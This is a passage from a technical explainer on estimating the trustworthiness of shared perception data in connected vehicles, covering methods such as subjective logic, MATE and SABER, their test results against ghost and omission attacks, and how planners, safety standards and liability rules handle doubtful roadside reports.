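| Roadside unit, discounted | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.745 |
| Van, discounted | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.635 |
| Roadside unit and van fused | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.776 |
| Second car, discounted | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.255 |
| All three fused | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.539 |

The final probability is close to 0.5, as in a grid cell with conflicting reports, but the opinion shows the conflict through substantial belief and disbelief and low uncertainty. A planner could treat this differently from a lack of data.

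Cumulative fusion, like other methods that assume independence, gives wrong results when one opinion is a copy of another. Fusing the roadside unit's discounted opinion with itself would raise the probability from 0.745 to 0.80 without any new evidence.

### Tests in European projects

*A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) applied the method to data from a roadside unit. The receiving vehicle ran four tests on the data, expressed each result as an opinion, and fused the opinions into one reliability estimate. The paper reports good results from a real-world experiment.

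Zhang, Nashashibi and Ben-Jemaa (2022) simulated a case like the turning scene. A building limited the ego vehicle's view at an intersection, and an attacker left a car out of its CPM while two honest vehicles reported it. The ego vehicle first detected a conflict between one station's report and another's, then identified the attacker by fusing the opinions. This is an easier test than a conflict between only two stations, because the honest vehicles outnumbered the attacker.

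The largest European effort was CONNECT, an EU-funded project. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official account of the project up to August 2025, CONNECT's software combines subjective logic with evidence gathered while vehicles are running, including attestation results and misbehaviour detection, then compares the result with a required trust level. 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the same comparison but treats subjective logic as only one way to calculate trust. It also calls for standard procedures and profiles, because without them two manufacturers could calculate different scores from the same evidence.

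Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust*, tested a prototype of the CONNECT software in simulated cooperative cruise control, where cars use radio messages to keep their distance. Under three types of false-data attack, combining several security mechanisms led to 86 percent fewer crashes than using a single one, such as misbehaviour detection. This is good evidence for combining sources, but it does not show that subjective logic combines them better than another method would. The attacks also did not involve lists of perceived objects.

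The CONNECT project also covered perceived objects. The CCAM Partnership's project summary, *CONNECT*, reports that the software filtered out untrustworthy data in an intersection scenario with attacks on perception, but it gives no detection or false-positive rates. In another scenario, on detecting slow-moving traffic, the team found that a distributed system needs careful design to avoid double counting.

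*Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025), an announcement from the French research institute IRT SystemX, describes a detection module that uses subjective logic among other methods. The institute and its partners, including Renault Ampere, ran the module in simulation and on a real vehicle. The announcement describes this as a first for the field but gives no error rates.

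### MATE: estimating both kinds of trust together

The examples so far took the ego vehicle's trust in each sender as given. In practice, that trust depends on whether the sender's reports were true, and whether they were true depends on which other senders the receiver trusts. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, address this circularity by estimating both together. MATE stands for Multi-Agent Trust Estimator. It runs on a central computer that collects object lists from vehicles and roadside sensors, and it keeps one Beta distribution for each sender and one for each object:

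1. It determines which places each sender can see, using the sender's lidar data, and matches the sender's objects with a merged list.
2. It updates the objects. A sender that reports an object adds its own trust score to the object's α. A sender that should see the object but does not report it adds its trust score to β. A sender without a view of the place adds nothing.
3. It updates the senders. Each one gains trust by reporting objects with high scores, and loses trust by reporting objects with low scores or omitting objects with high ones.

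Suppose a roadside unit with a trust score of 0.9 and car B with 0.6 both report the oncoming car, while car C, also at 0.6, should see it but does not report it. Starting from α = β = 1, the object's α rises to 2.5 and its β to 1.6, so its score is 0.61. The roadside unit and car B each receive a mark of 0.61 for this object, and car C receives 0.39. If the disagreement continues, the gap widens with each frame. MATE can also give extra weight to low marks, so that senders lose trust faster than they gain it.

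In the merged list, a sender's influence on an object's position depends on the sender's trust score. MATE flags objects with low scores but keeps them in the list, because later evidence about them can still correct the senders' scores.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA at intersections with four senders. When one sender reported stationary ghosts, MATE removed 94 percent of the error the attack had added to the merged list. The paper's introduction gives this figure for the method in general, but it comes from this case alone. When two compromised senders reported ghosts that moved at random, the average reduction was 76 percent. These ghosts had little chance of confirming one another because their movement was random. In a third case, one sender left out two real objects. The merged list hardly changed because other senders reported them, but the attacker's trust score still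 fell quickly.

The introduction also states that MATE detects compromised senders with "near 90% accuracy". This figure is the average distance of the trust scores from the wrong end of the scale, not the share of attackers that MATE caught. A value of 87 percent means that honest senders score around 0.87 and compromised ones around 0.13.

### One lie among many true reports

A single score for each sender can stay high while the sender repeatedly leaves out one object, and collecting more data does not fix this. Suppose that in each of 50 frames, or five seconds at ten frames a second, a compromised roadside unit reports 19 objects correctly but leaves out the oncoming car. The receiver counts 950 confirmed results and 50 contradicted ones, so the pooled score is 951/1002, or 0.95. A score for the oncoming car alone would be 1/52, or 0.02.

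Liu and colleagues call this cross-object evidence dilution. Watching for longer does not help, because true and false reports keep accumulating in the same proportion and the pooled score stays near 0.95. Giving contradictions four times the weight lowers the score to 0.83, but an honest sender that makes scattered mistakes in 5 percent of its reports has the same counts and would receive the same lower score.

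Their method, SABER, uses MATE for a general estimate and adds a second stage that examines individual pairs of one sender and one object:

1. **Screening.** For each pair, the receiver keeps a cumulative sum that rises when the sender omits a supported object or reports an unsupported one, and falls towards zero otherwise. An omission counts only if the sender's message arrived and the sender had declared the place visible. The second stage takes up only objects near at least one sender.
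2. **Reference.** The other senders' reports determine how likely the object is to be real. The assessed sender has no part in this, either now or through its past influence on the others' scores.
3. **Separate score.** The pair receives its own Beta score, starting from the sender's general trust. Contradictions from the screening period count immediately, and a contradiction has more weight when the other senders' evidence is clear.
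4. **Cap.** The sender's final trust score cannot exceed its lowest pair score. The receiver flags the sender if this falls below 0.1.

The cumulative sum can be written as

S_new = max(0, S_old + ℓ)

Here ℓ is ln(p₁/p₀) for a suspicious frame and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a normal one, where p₀ is the usual rate of suspicious frames and p₁ is the rate to detect. With illustrative values of 0.05 and 0.5, a suspicious frame adds 2.3 and a normal frame subtracts 0.64. Four normal frames are therefore enough to cancel one missed detection. Four misses in a row bring the sum to 9.2, which moves the pair to the second stage if the threshold is 8.

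Suppose the other senders' reports, which serve as the reference, give a probability q of 0.9 that the oncoming car is real. If the assessed sender omits the car, its consistency is 1 − q, or 0.1, and the evidence is weighted in proportion to |2q − 1|, which is 0.8. If q is 0.5, the weight is zero and the omission does not affect the score.

### How well SABER detected attackers

Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V with three to five vehicles, one of them an attacker. Each case had ten frames without an attack, followed by ten with one. The table shows the results, in percent, for a single falsified object.

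| Attack | Attackers flagged, MATE | Honest senders flagged, MATE | Attackers flagged, SABER | Honest senders flagged, SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from an object list | 97.2 | 14.5 | 90.3 | 3.5 |
| Ghost in an object list | 11.4 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 5.6 |
| Removal in shared features | 94.7 | 26.0 | 85.9 | 1.3 |
| Ghost in shared features | 34.3 | 20.7 | 87.6 | 1.4 |

MATE caught more removals, but before the attack began it had already flagged between 22 and 28 percent of honest senders, compared with at most 1.5 percent for SABER. For ghosts in object lists, MATE did little better than chance at any threshold. A new ghost has no history to contradict it, and the attacker's own reports support it. Quadrupling MATE's penalty for contradictions increased detection of these ghosts to 36 percent but also raised the false-positive rate to 32 percent.

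Excluding the assessed sender from the reference was essential. When the researchers included it and kept the same threshold, detection fell from 90.3 to 5.5 percent for removals and from 100 percent to zero for ghosts. Replacing the separate scores with a pooled score lowered detection to 69 percent for removals and 75 percent for ghosts. These losses came partly from a shift in the scores, but even with adjusted thresholds, both versions flagged more honest senders than the full method did.

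SABER's perfect result for ghosts depends on how long the attack lasts. It flagged 1.2 percent of attackers after five frames, 26.6 percent after seven and 100 percent after ten. At ten frames a second, SABER would therefore rarely flag the sender of a ghost that appeared for only half a second. After five frames, attackers already scored lower than honest senders in about 95 percent of comparisons, but seldom below the threshold of 0.1. Removals were easier to catch early, with 75 percent flagged by then. SABER also wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of honest senders. At that rate, a receiver with ten honest senders in range would wrongly flag one at about every second check on average.

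Liu and colleagues state that SABER offers no guarantee against attacks that last a frame or two or that switch between objects. They also say it cannot settle a dispute if no honest sender sees the object, and may not be able to if only one does. The study leaves out attackers who falsely claim that an object is outside their view. This matters for CPMs because a roadside unit that omits the oncoming car could also report that stretch of road as hidden. The receiver would lose the warning, and SABER would not count the omission against the unit.

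### Missing and misleading histories

A receiver has no record by which to judge a newcomer. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) points out that brief contacts between vehicles make long-term monitoring difficult. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h and with a radio range of 300 metres, can exchange messages for about 22 seconds. When a car changes its pseudonym, the record ends even sooner, and an attacker with a bad score can start again. If receivers gave all newcomers a low score to prevent this, they would distrust an honest car again after each change.

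Hallyburton and Pajic suggest a wide prior for newcomers to limit their early influence. In MATE's formulas, however, a sender's influence depends on the mean of its distribution. A wide prior centred on 0.5 mainly lets the first few results move the score quickly, so limiting a newcomer's influence requires a lower mean. Other evidence could also help, such as attestation results, which are available before a sender has reported anything. In a presentation on CONNECT, IRT SystemX lists these results as a source of trust and acknowledges that users' privacy expectations restrict what evidence a system may collect.

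An attacker can build up a long good record and then lie when it is worthwhile. With simple counting, a sender with 1,000 confirmed reports would need about 1,000 contradicted ones to fall to 0.5. Gradually forgetting old results reduces that number. At an ω of 0.01, the receiver never holds more than the equivalent of 100 results, and the score reaches 0.5 after 69 contradictions. That still takes about seven seconds at ten updates a second, which is longer than many left turns. SABER also limits the value of a good record by starting each new pair at the sender's general score with a fixed amount of prior evidence, however long the record is. The OPV2V tests gave each attacker only one second of honest behaviour, so they do not show how SABER handles a sender that has earned trust over months.

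An honest sender with a unique view may lose trust because others do not confirm its reports. MATE avoids this if it correctly estimates what the others can see, but its estimate is a flat map that treats everything up to the furthest laser return in each direction as visible. If a car's lidar beams pass over a parked car and hit a wall behind it, the map shows the space between the parked car and the wall as visible. A child standing there would be hidden from the first car, but that car's failure to report the child would count against a roadside unit that reported the child. The first car would also lose trust if others confirmed the child.

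Colluding senders can do more damage because they corrupt the reference used to score senders. In MATE, two attackers with scores of 0.6 who report the same ghost outweigh an honest roadside unit with a score of 0.9 that sees an empty road. The ghost's score becomes 2.2/4.1, or 0.54, and the roadside unit starts to receive lower marks than the attackers. One car with two valid pseudonyms could have the same effect. Song and Barber list such false identities and collusion among the known weaknesses of reputation models. Hallyburton and Pajic propose adding highly trusted senders that can outweigh the others. In traffic, these would most likely be roadside units.

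### A roadside unit's record and a passing car's

A roadside unit is better suited to this role because its identity can remain stable. A commuter's car that passes the unit twice a day, 250 working days a year, and checks ten objects each time collects 5,000 results a year. Shahariar and Phillips add that roadside units stay where events happen and can gather more information than moving vehicles, so they are also better placed to judge passing vehicles.

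A record this long can hold separate counts for different kinds of cases. Suppose a unit was right about 990 of 1,000 cars by day but only 30 of 40 pedestrians at night. Its pooled score is 0.98, while its score for pedestrians at night is 0.74. Separate counts keep the many easy cases from hiding the few difficult ones, much as SABER's separate scores do for individual objects. A passing car can't provide enough results for this, so the receiver has to rely more on checks it can make at that moment.

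The record can also become outdated suddenly. A repair, a new detector or a break-in changes the unit without changing its identity, so earlier results become weak evidence of its present reliability. If attestation shows that the software has changed, the receiver has a reason to move the score back towards the prior.

SABER's cap could be too severe for a roadside unit. If the unit always mistakes an advertisement for a pedestrian, passing cars will contradict it while they are in view. The low score for the advertisement would then limit trust in the unit's report of an oncoming car, which may be correct. Applying the low score only to the advertisement would keep the correct report, but it would also let an attacker caught in one lie continue with others.

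The most relevant results for the left turn are those for cars that were hidden when the unit reported them. If 40 such cars have later appeared as reported and no unreported car has appeared, the unit's score for hidden cars is 41/42, or 0.98, but an attacker who reported accurately until one particular turn would have the same score.

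## Driving decisions under doubtful reports

The lorry still blocks the ego vehicle's view, and the roadside unit's next report may be wrong even if the unit has a good record. The ego vehicle's planner can use the report in several ways, which the table lists by the harm a false report could do.

| Use of the report | If the report is false | If the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | No effect | The vehicle is as safe as it would be without a radio |
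| Look harder at the reported place | Some computing time, perhaps a false detection | The vehicle's own sensors detect the object sooner |
| Slow down gently | A few seconds' delay | A shorter stopping distance |
| Brake hard | A car behind may hit the vehicle | The vehicle may avoid a collision |
| Proceed because a hidden lane is reported clear | The vehicle may hit a road user it cannot see | A shorter wait |

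The vehicle can check a doubtful report by lowering the amount of evidence its own detector needs at the reported location. Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, gives the example of a driver-assistance system that normally takes 400 milliseconds to recognise a risk but would take only 100 with a V2X report. At 15 m/s, the vehicle would travel 4.5 metres less before recognising the risk. However, the lower threshold also makes it easier for a few stray laser returns to be mistaken for a reported object that does not exist, so the vehicle's own detection is no longer fully independent of the report.

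### The cost of braking and of not braking

Suppose an unavoided collision costs 100 times as much as a needless hard brake, and braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability that the reported object is real and in the way, not braking has an expected cost of 100p. Braking is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Braking is the better choice when

100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101

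The threshold is therefore about 1 percent. If braking prevented only half of the collisions, it would be about 2 percent.

Under this rule, a vehicle would still brake for reports from a sender that is right only once in 20 times, although 19 of the 20 stops would be needless. An attacker with a very poor trust score could therefore stop traffic. If the planner used subjective logic with a base rate of 0.5, it would even brake for every report from a completely distrusted sender.

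A flood of ghosts can also make the vehicle ignore true reports. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2 percent, are true. If attackers add 9,000 ghosts that look the same, the share of true reports falls to 0.2 percent, and under the rule the vehicle ignores all 10,000 reports.

Gentle slowing gives the planner a better option between these extremes. If it carries a twentieth of the penalty of a hard brake and prevents 60 percent of the collisions, it is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.08 percent, and hard braking becomes the better choice only above 2.3 percent. A ghost object from a doubtful report would then delay traffic without bringing it to a sudden stop.

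The benefit of slowing can be large. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits the pedestrian at about 41 km/h. Slowing also gives the ego vehicle's own sensors more time to confirm or rule out the reported object.

### Adding caution but never removing it

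Many designers would never let shared data make the vehicle less careful. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, by Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, applies this rule in a design with three states: default, cautious and fallback. A hazard report can only move the vehicle from default to cautious, where it drives more slowly and avoids unnecessary sideways manoeuvres. Emergency braking and requests for the driver to take over still require a detection by the vehicle's own sensors.

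The vehicle starts to slow when the reported hazard is beyond its own detection range, d_int, but no further away than d_int + d_tr. Here d_tr is the distance it needs to slow down comfortably:

d_tr = (v_max² − v_c²) / (2a)

For example, with a motorway speed v_max of 130 km/h, a cautious speed v_c of 90 km/h and a gentle deceleration a of 2 m/s², the distance d_tr is 170 metres. If the detection range is 150 metres, the vehicle responds to hazards reported between 150 and 320 metres ahead. If it has slowed to 90 km/h when its own sensors detect the hazard at 150 metres, it has 6 seconds to collision instead of 4.2, and it needs a deceleration of 2.1 m/s² instead of 4.3 to stop in time.

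The safety argument compares this vehicle with one that receives no reports. If a report is missing, both are in the same position. If a report is false, the first vehicle slows down until its sensors find nothing, then speeds up again. If the reported distance is wrong, it slows too late or returns to normal speed too early, but it is never faster than the other vehicle. The paper concludes that the extended system is at least as safe in every case. It sees no risk of a rear-end collision because the braking stays within comfortable limits, but a driver following too closely or not paying attention could still hit a gently braking car.

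The tests in the CARLA simulator used a stationary hazard on a motorway, where only distance limits what the vehicle can detect. In the turning scene at an intersection, however, the oncoming car may be only 60 metres away, well within the sensors' range but hidden behind the lorry. Under the published conditions, the vehicle would treat the lack of an onboard detection as a sign that the car is not there and return to its default state. To handle this scene, the design would need to replace the detection range with a map of what the vehicle's sensors can see.

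The rule also helps against false positions if the planner keeps clear of both the position measured by the vehicle's own lidar and the one in the merged list. An attacker could then no longer make a stopped car appear to be out of the lane. False cut-ins would still work, because they make the planner more cautious.

Developers can unknowingly break the rule that a missing report must not make the vehicle less cautious. If they find that roadside units nearly always warn of hidden pedestrians, they may let the vehicle approach blind corners faster when it receives no warning. One test is to check that the vehicle drives no slower with its radio disconnected than with it connected and receiving no hazard reports.

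### The value of a clear lane

Forbidding a vehicle to act on a report that a lane is clear gives up much of what makes the roadside unit useful. When a lorry blocks its view, an ego vehicle that already assumes a car may be coming from behind the lorry will wait whether or not the unit reports one. Only a report that the lane is clear would change its behaviour. Since it can't act on that report, it has to creep forward until it can see past the lorry, or wait for the lorry to move.

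A "clear" report needs much stronger evidence than a hazard report. Suppose a car is in the hidden lane 20 percent of the time, and the roadside unit misses 1 percent of cars but never reports a car in an empty lane. When it reports none, the probability of a car is

0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) = 0.25 percent

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as waiting a few more seconds, the ego vehicle should turn only when the probability of a collision is below about 0.01 percent. With one roadside unit, the probability is 0.25 percent, which is too high. Two sensors with independent errors would reduce it to 0.0025 percent, but if half of each sensor's misses came from fog that affects both, it would be at least 0.125 percent, which is still too high.

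As an exception, a planner could act on "clear" reports at intersections where the operator has measured how often the sensors at that site miss cars, including at night and in rain.

### The Ohio State study

Redmill and Srinivasan (2025), in *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, connected misbehaviour detection to a planner and tested the combined system in simulation at Ohio State University. Connected vehicles sent object lists and the outline of the free space they perceived. The ego vehicle lowered a sender's trust score when the sender reported an object in space that the ego vehicle or another vehicle saw as free. Scores started at 0.7, and the ego vehicle permanently excluded any sender whose score fell below 0.5.

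The ego vehicle merged the remaining reports and tracked the objects. Every 0.05 seconds it calculated a new path for the next two or three seconds, limiting the total collision risk to 10 percent. It divided this 10 percent among the relevant objects and moments, with a smaller share requiring a wider margin. If the position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, allowing a 1 percent risk adds roughly 1.2 metres to the margin and allowing 0.1 percent adds 1.5. The planner ignored the uncertainty when predicted positions were more than three car lengths (about 14 metres) apart. The calculation deliberately overestimates the risk, so the modelled risk was below 10 percent, but a public road would need a much stricter limit.

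In one scene, the ego vehicle approached a T-junction to turn left while an attacker reported a ghost car turning across its path. An honest vehicle could see that the reported location was empty. The ego vehicle first suspected the attacker after 6.3 seconds and excluded it after about 7. At the simulation's top speed of 10 m/s, a vehicle can travel about 7 metres between suspicion and exclusion. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ego vehicle took longer to exclude the attacker, which briefly regained trust when another car blocked the honest vehicle's view.

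In a second scene, an attacker put a ghost ahead of a real stopped car at a four-way intersection. The attacker's trust score rose at first because no other connected vehicle was in range to contradict it. Once one arrived, the score fell, and the ego vehicle excluded the attacker before reaching the intersection. The ego vehicle then steered around the real car as it would have without the attack.

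This is a good result for the detector, but the planner never had to act on a partly trusted report, because trust only determined whether it received a sender's objects. The risk calculation accounted for uncertainty about an object's position but not about its existence. A better-integrated planner would also use the probability that an object exists, for instance by slowing for a doubtful object and braking for a likely one.

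In another scene, two connected vehicles reported a car approaching a T-junction that the ego vehicle could not see. The ego vehicle used the reports to complete its left turn without waiting, rather than just to drive more cautiously. It turned without a collision, and the planner found a valid path at every step. If the reports had placed the hidden car 10 metres too far away, the same planner could have accepted a gap that was too small.

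Redmill and Srinivasan assumed synchronized data, a perfectly known ego position and continuous attacks. Their method detects only added objects, and they estimate that detecting removed objects would require at least two honest vehicles with overlapping views. The detector also wrongly suspected honest vehicles at the busy intersection, which is serious when exclusion is permanent. It mostly missed errors in a sender's own position below 0.4 metres and 10 degrees.

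### Planning against guaranteed bounds

A planner can avoid probabilities by considering every place a road user might be. Narri, Alanwar and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Situational Awareness with V2X Communication and Set-membership Estimation*, did this for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle at a Scania test track. Another vehicle and a roadside unit could see the pedestrian and sent CPMs. The ego vehicle calculated a set guaranteed to contain the pedestrian's true position and speed if measurement errors and changes in movement stayed within assumed limits.

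As a one-dimensional example, suppose a pedestrian is between 10 and 12 metres along the road and moves at no more than 2 m/s. Half a second later, the pedestrian must be between 9 and 13 metres. If a roadside unit then measures the pedestrian's position as 12.5 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre, the pedestrian must also be between 11.5 and 13.5 metres. Both conditions hold only between 11.5 and 13 metres, so the planner must keep the vehicle clear of that whole stretch.

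The guarantee holds only if errors stay within the limits. About one error in 20 exceeds the 95 percent confidence value in a CPM, so that value can't serve as a firm limit. If a receiver treated ten independent values as firm limits, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them excluded the true value.

A dishonest sender can do the same on purpose with a false report. In the example, a claimed position of 13.4 metres with an error of at most half a metre would shrink the range to between 12.9 and 13 metres and leave out a pedestrian who is really at 11. This claim would not reveal a problem because it overlaps the earlier range, whereas a claim of 16 metres with the same error would contradict it. To guard against this, the receiver could keep clear of all the reported ranges instead of only their overlap. That follows the rule of adding caution, but the area to avoid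 grows with every careless or dishonest sender.

### Integrity levels and outside data

Safety engineers determine how reliable a function must be before they decide which data it may use. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, grades hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Two further standards cover other causes of false reports. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks.

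The function that decides whether to turn left includes the roadside unit's camera, which the car's manufacturer neither built nor maintains. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) therefore defines the system to include the network and the roadside sensors as well as the vehicle. *S2V2X*, a framework published by SAE, treats V2X as another sensor subsystem with its own safety targets.

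ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a strict requirement between independent parts, so two independent level B sensors can together meet a level D requirement. This works well if a roadside unit and the vehicle's own radar both observe the same car. In the turning scene, only the roadside unit observes the car, so the unit would have to meet the full requirement alone.

Until a sender can show such a level, its data can support only the milder responses. Autotalks similarly says that a receiver without an ASIL should not start automatic braking, but may warn the driver, build up brake pressure or tighten the seat belts. Autotalks sells receivers, so it has an interest in this distinction, but the graded response agrees with the calculation above.

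### Requirements for a roadside unit

5GAA's *Intersection Safety via Infrastructure Sensor-Sharing* (2024) calculates the detection range a roadside unit needs for the receiving vehicle to react in time. In its example, both cars travel at 20 m/s. The receiving car needs 5 seconds to brake to a stop at 4 m/s², its driver takes 2.4 seconds to react, and the data are 0.2 seconds old. The other car travels 152 metres in those 7.6 seconds. A 20 percent reserve raises this to 182.4 metres, and placing the sensor on the far side of a wide intersection adds 34.4 metres, so the sensor needs a range of 216.8 metres.

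If the receiving driver only has to start reacting before the other car arrives, 96.8 metres is enough. An automated vehicle that reacts in half a second would need about 171 metres to stop under the same assumptions. For pedestrians, who move more slowly, the report's figure is 40 to 51 metres.

The report also requires positions to be accurate to 1.8 metres, half a lane, at a confidence level of 95 percent. That may be adequate for a warning, but one position in 20 with a larger error is a lot for a planner that accepts a gap based on those positions. The decision to turn depends mainly on how often the unit misses a car altogether, which neither the range requirement nor the accuracy requirement limits.

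5GAA leaves the receiver's risk assessment to each implementer. Its recommendations for the SDSM standard include a common method for calculating errors and confidence, profiles for applications such as collision warning and vehicle control, and test procedures for certification. Without these, a manufacturer cannot assume that the same confidence value has the same meaning when it comes from two different certified roadside units, or that either unit's data is good enough for driving decisions.

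### When the messages stop

A vehicle also needs a plan for losing the data halfway through a manoeuvre. The data may stop because of a congested channel, a failed unit or an attack, and the ego vehicle cannot tell which. It can stop if it has not yet entered the oncoming lane, but stopping in the middle of that lane may be the most dangerous choice.

A vehicle should start a turn across oncoming traffic only if the last message it received shows that it can finish safely without another. If a trustworthy report shows the oncoming lane clear for 100 metres, and no car there travels faster than 20 m/s, an unseen car needs at least 5 seconds from the time of measurement to arrive. If the report is half a second old and the turn takes 3 seconds, the vehicle has 1.5 seconds to spare, even if it receives nothing more. With only 60 metres clear, a car could arrive 2.5 seconds after the turn starts,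 before the vehicle has finished, so the vehicle would have to wait.

When the planner in the Ohio State study found no acceptable path, its general fallback was to slow the vehicle along its current path, stopping if necessary, until it found one. The planner used this fallback in less than 2 percent of the control steps in the scenes with only the vehicle's own sensors.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, provides for a request that the driver take over and a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond. Most field trials of shared perception also rely on a driver, a fallback that a robotaxi doesn't have. In a demonstration at an intersection in Helmond, the Netherlands (van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues, 2023, *SECREDAS*), a test vehicle compared a roadside unit's object data with data from its own sensors and sent a warning when they conflicted. Another vehicle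 displayed the warning to its driver. If the traffic lights seemed to be under attack, the roadside unit sent a request for all of them to flash so that everyone would approach with care. The driver was responsible for safety throughout, and *SECREDAS* proposed the functions only as driver assistance.

### Responsibility for a false report

At present the manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is safe, whatever data it receives. This fits the rule that shared data may only make the vehicle more cautious, because the safety case then does not depend on the road operator. If the vehicle is to rely on a "clear" report when making a turn, the operator also has to commit to how often its sensors may miss a car, how soon it will repair a fault, and how it will announce an outage.

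5GAA calls the missing basis "mutual trust", meaning that the receiver should be able to judge the data using information sent with them and knowledge of how the sender's system was developed, maintained and operated. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021) had already pointed out that different engineers can make the same distributed function safe in different ways. For example, a road operator might rely on the vehicle to check every report, while the manufacturer relies on the operator to send only correct ones.

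The route the data take could also affect liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, can treat a digital service as part of a product if the product needs the service to perform a function and the manufacturer controls it. A manufacturer that passes roadside data to its cars through its own servers may therefore be more exposed to liability than one whose cars receive a city's public broadcasts directly. Using its own servers also lets the manufacturer filter the data or block data from a faulty intersection for its whole fleet.

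### Car parks and factory yards

In some places, automated vehicles already rely mainly on infrastructure sensors. In one form of automated valet parking, the driver leaves the car at the entrance, and sensors in the building detect obstacles while a central computer guides the car to a space. German authorities approved such a system by Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for driverless use at Stuttgart Airport in 2022. BMW uses a similar system at its Dingolfing factory, where lidars along the route guide newly built cars across the site.

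These systems treat received data as permission to proceed, the riskiest use in the table, but they limit the possible harm, mainly by keeping speeds low. Suppose a car automatically brakes at 4 m/s² if it receives no valid command for 0.3 seconds. At 10 km/h it stops within 1.8 metres of where it received its last command, while at 50 km/h it would need 28 metres. Because each command expires so quickly, jamming the radio only makes the cars stop, and a stationary car in a car park is a nuisance but seldom a danger.

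A closed area also reduces the variety of situations. The operator can place sensors so that their views overlap, keep most pedestrians out of a factory yard, and test every metre of the route. With a single operator, it is clear who calibrates the sensors, approves software updates and can stop all the cars at once. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, cover valet parking and allow the system to use the facility's sensors.

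Because one central computer controls the cars, an attacker who takes it over could move many of them at once. Short-range sensors on each car and an emergency stop that works independently of that computer would limit the damage. At low speed, even ultrasonic parking sensors with a range of a few metres can detect an obstacle in time for the car to stop.

A left turn on a public road has none of these protections. The oncoming car travels at 50 km/h or more, anyone may step into the road, and the roadside unit, the ego vehicle and the oncoming car usually have three different owners. Operators could reproduce some of these protections, for example by lowering the speed limit at an equipped intersection or by opening it first to a single bus fleet under contract with the city.
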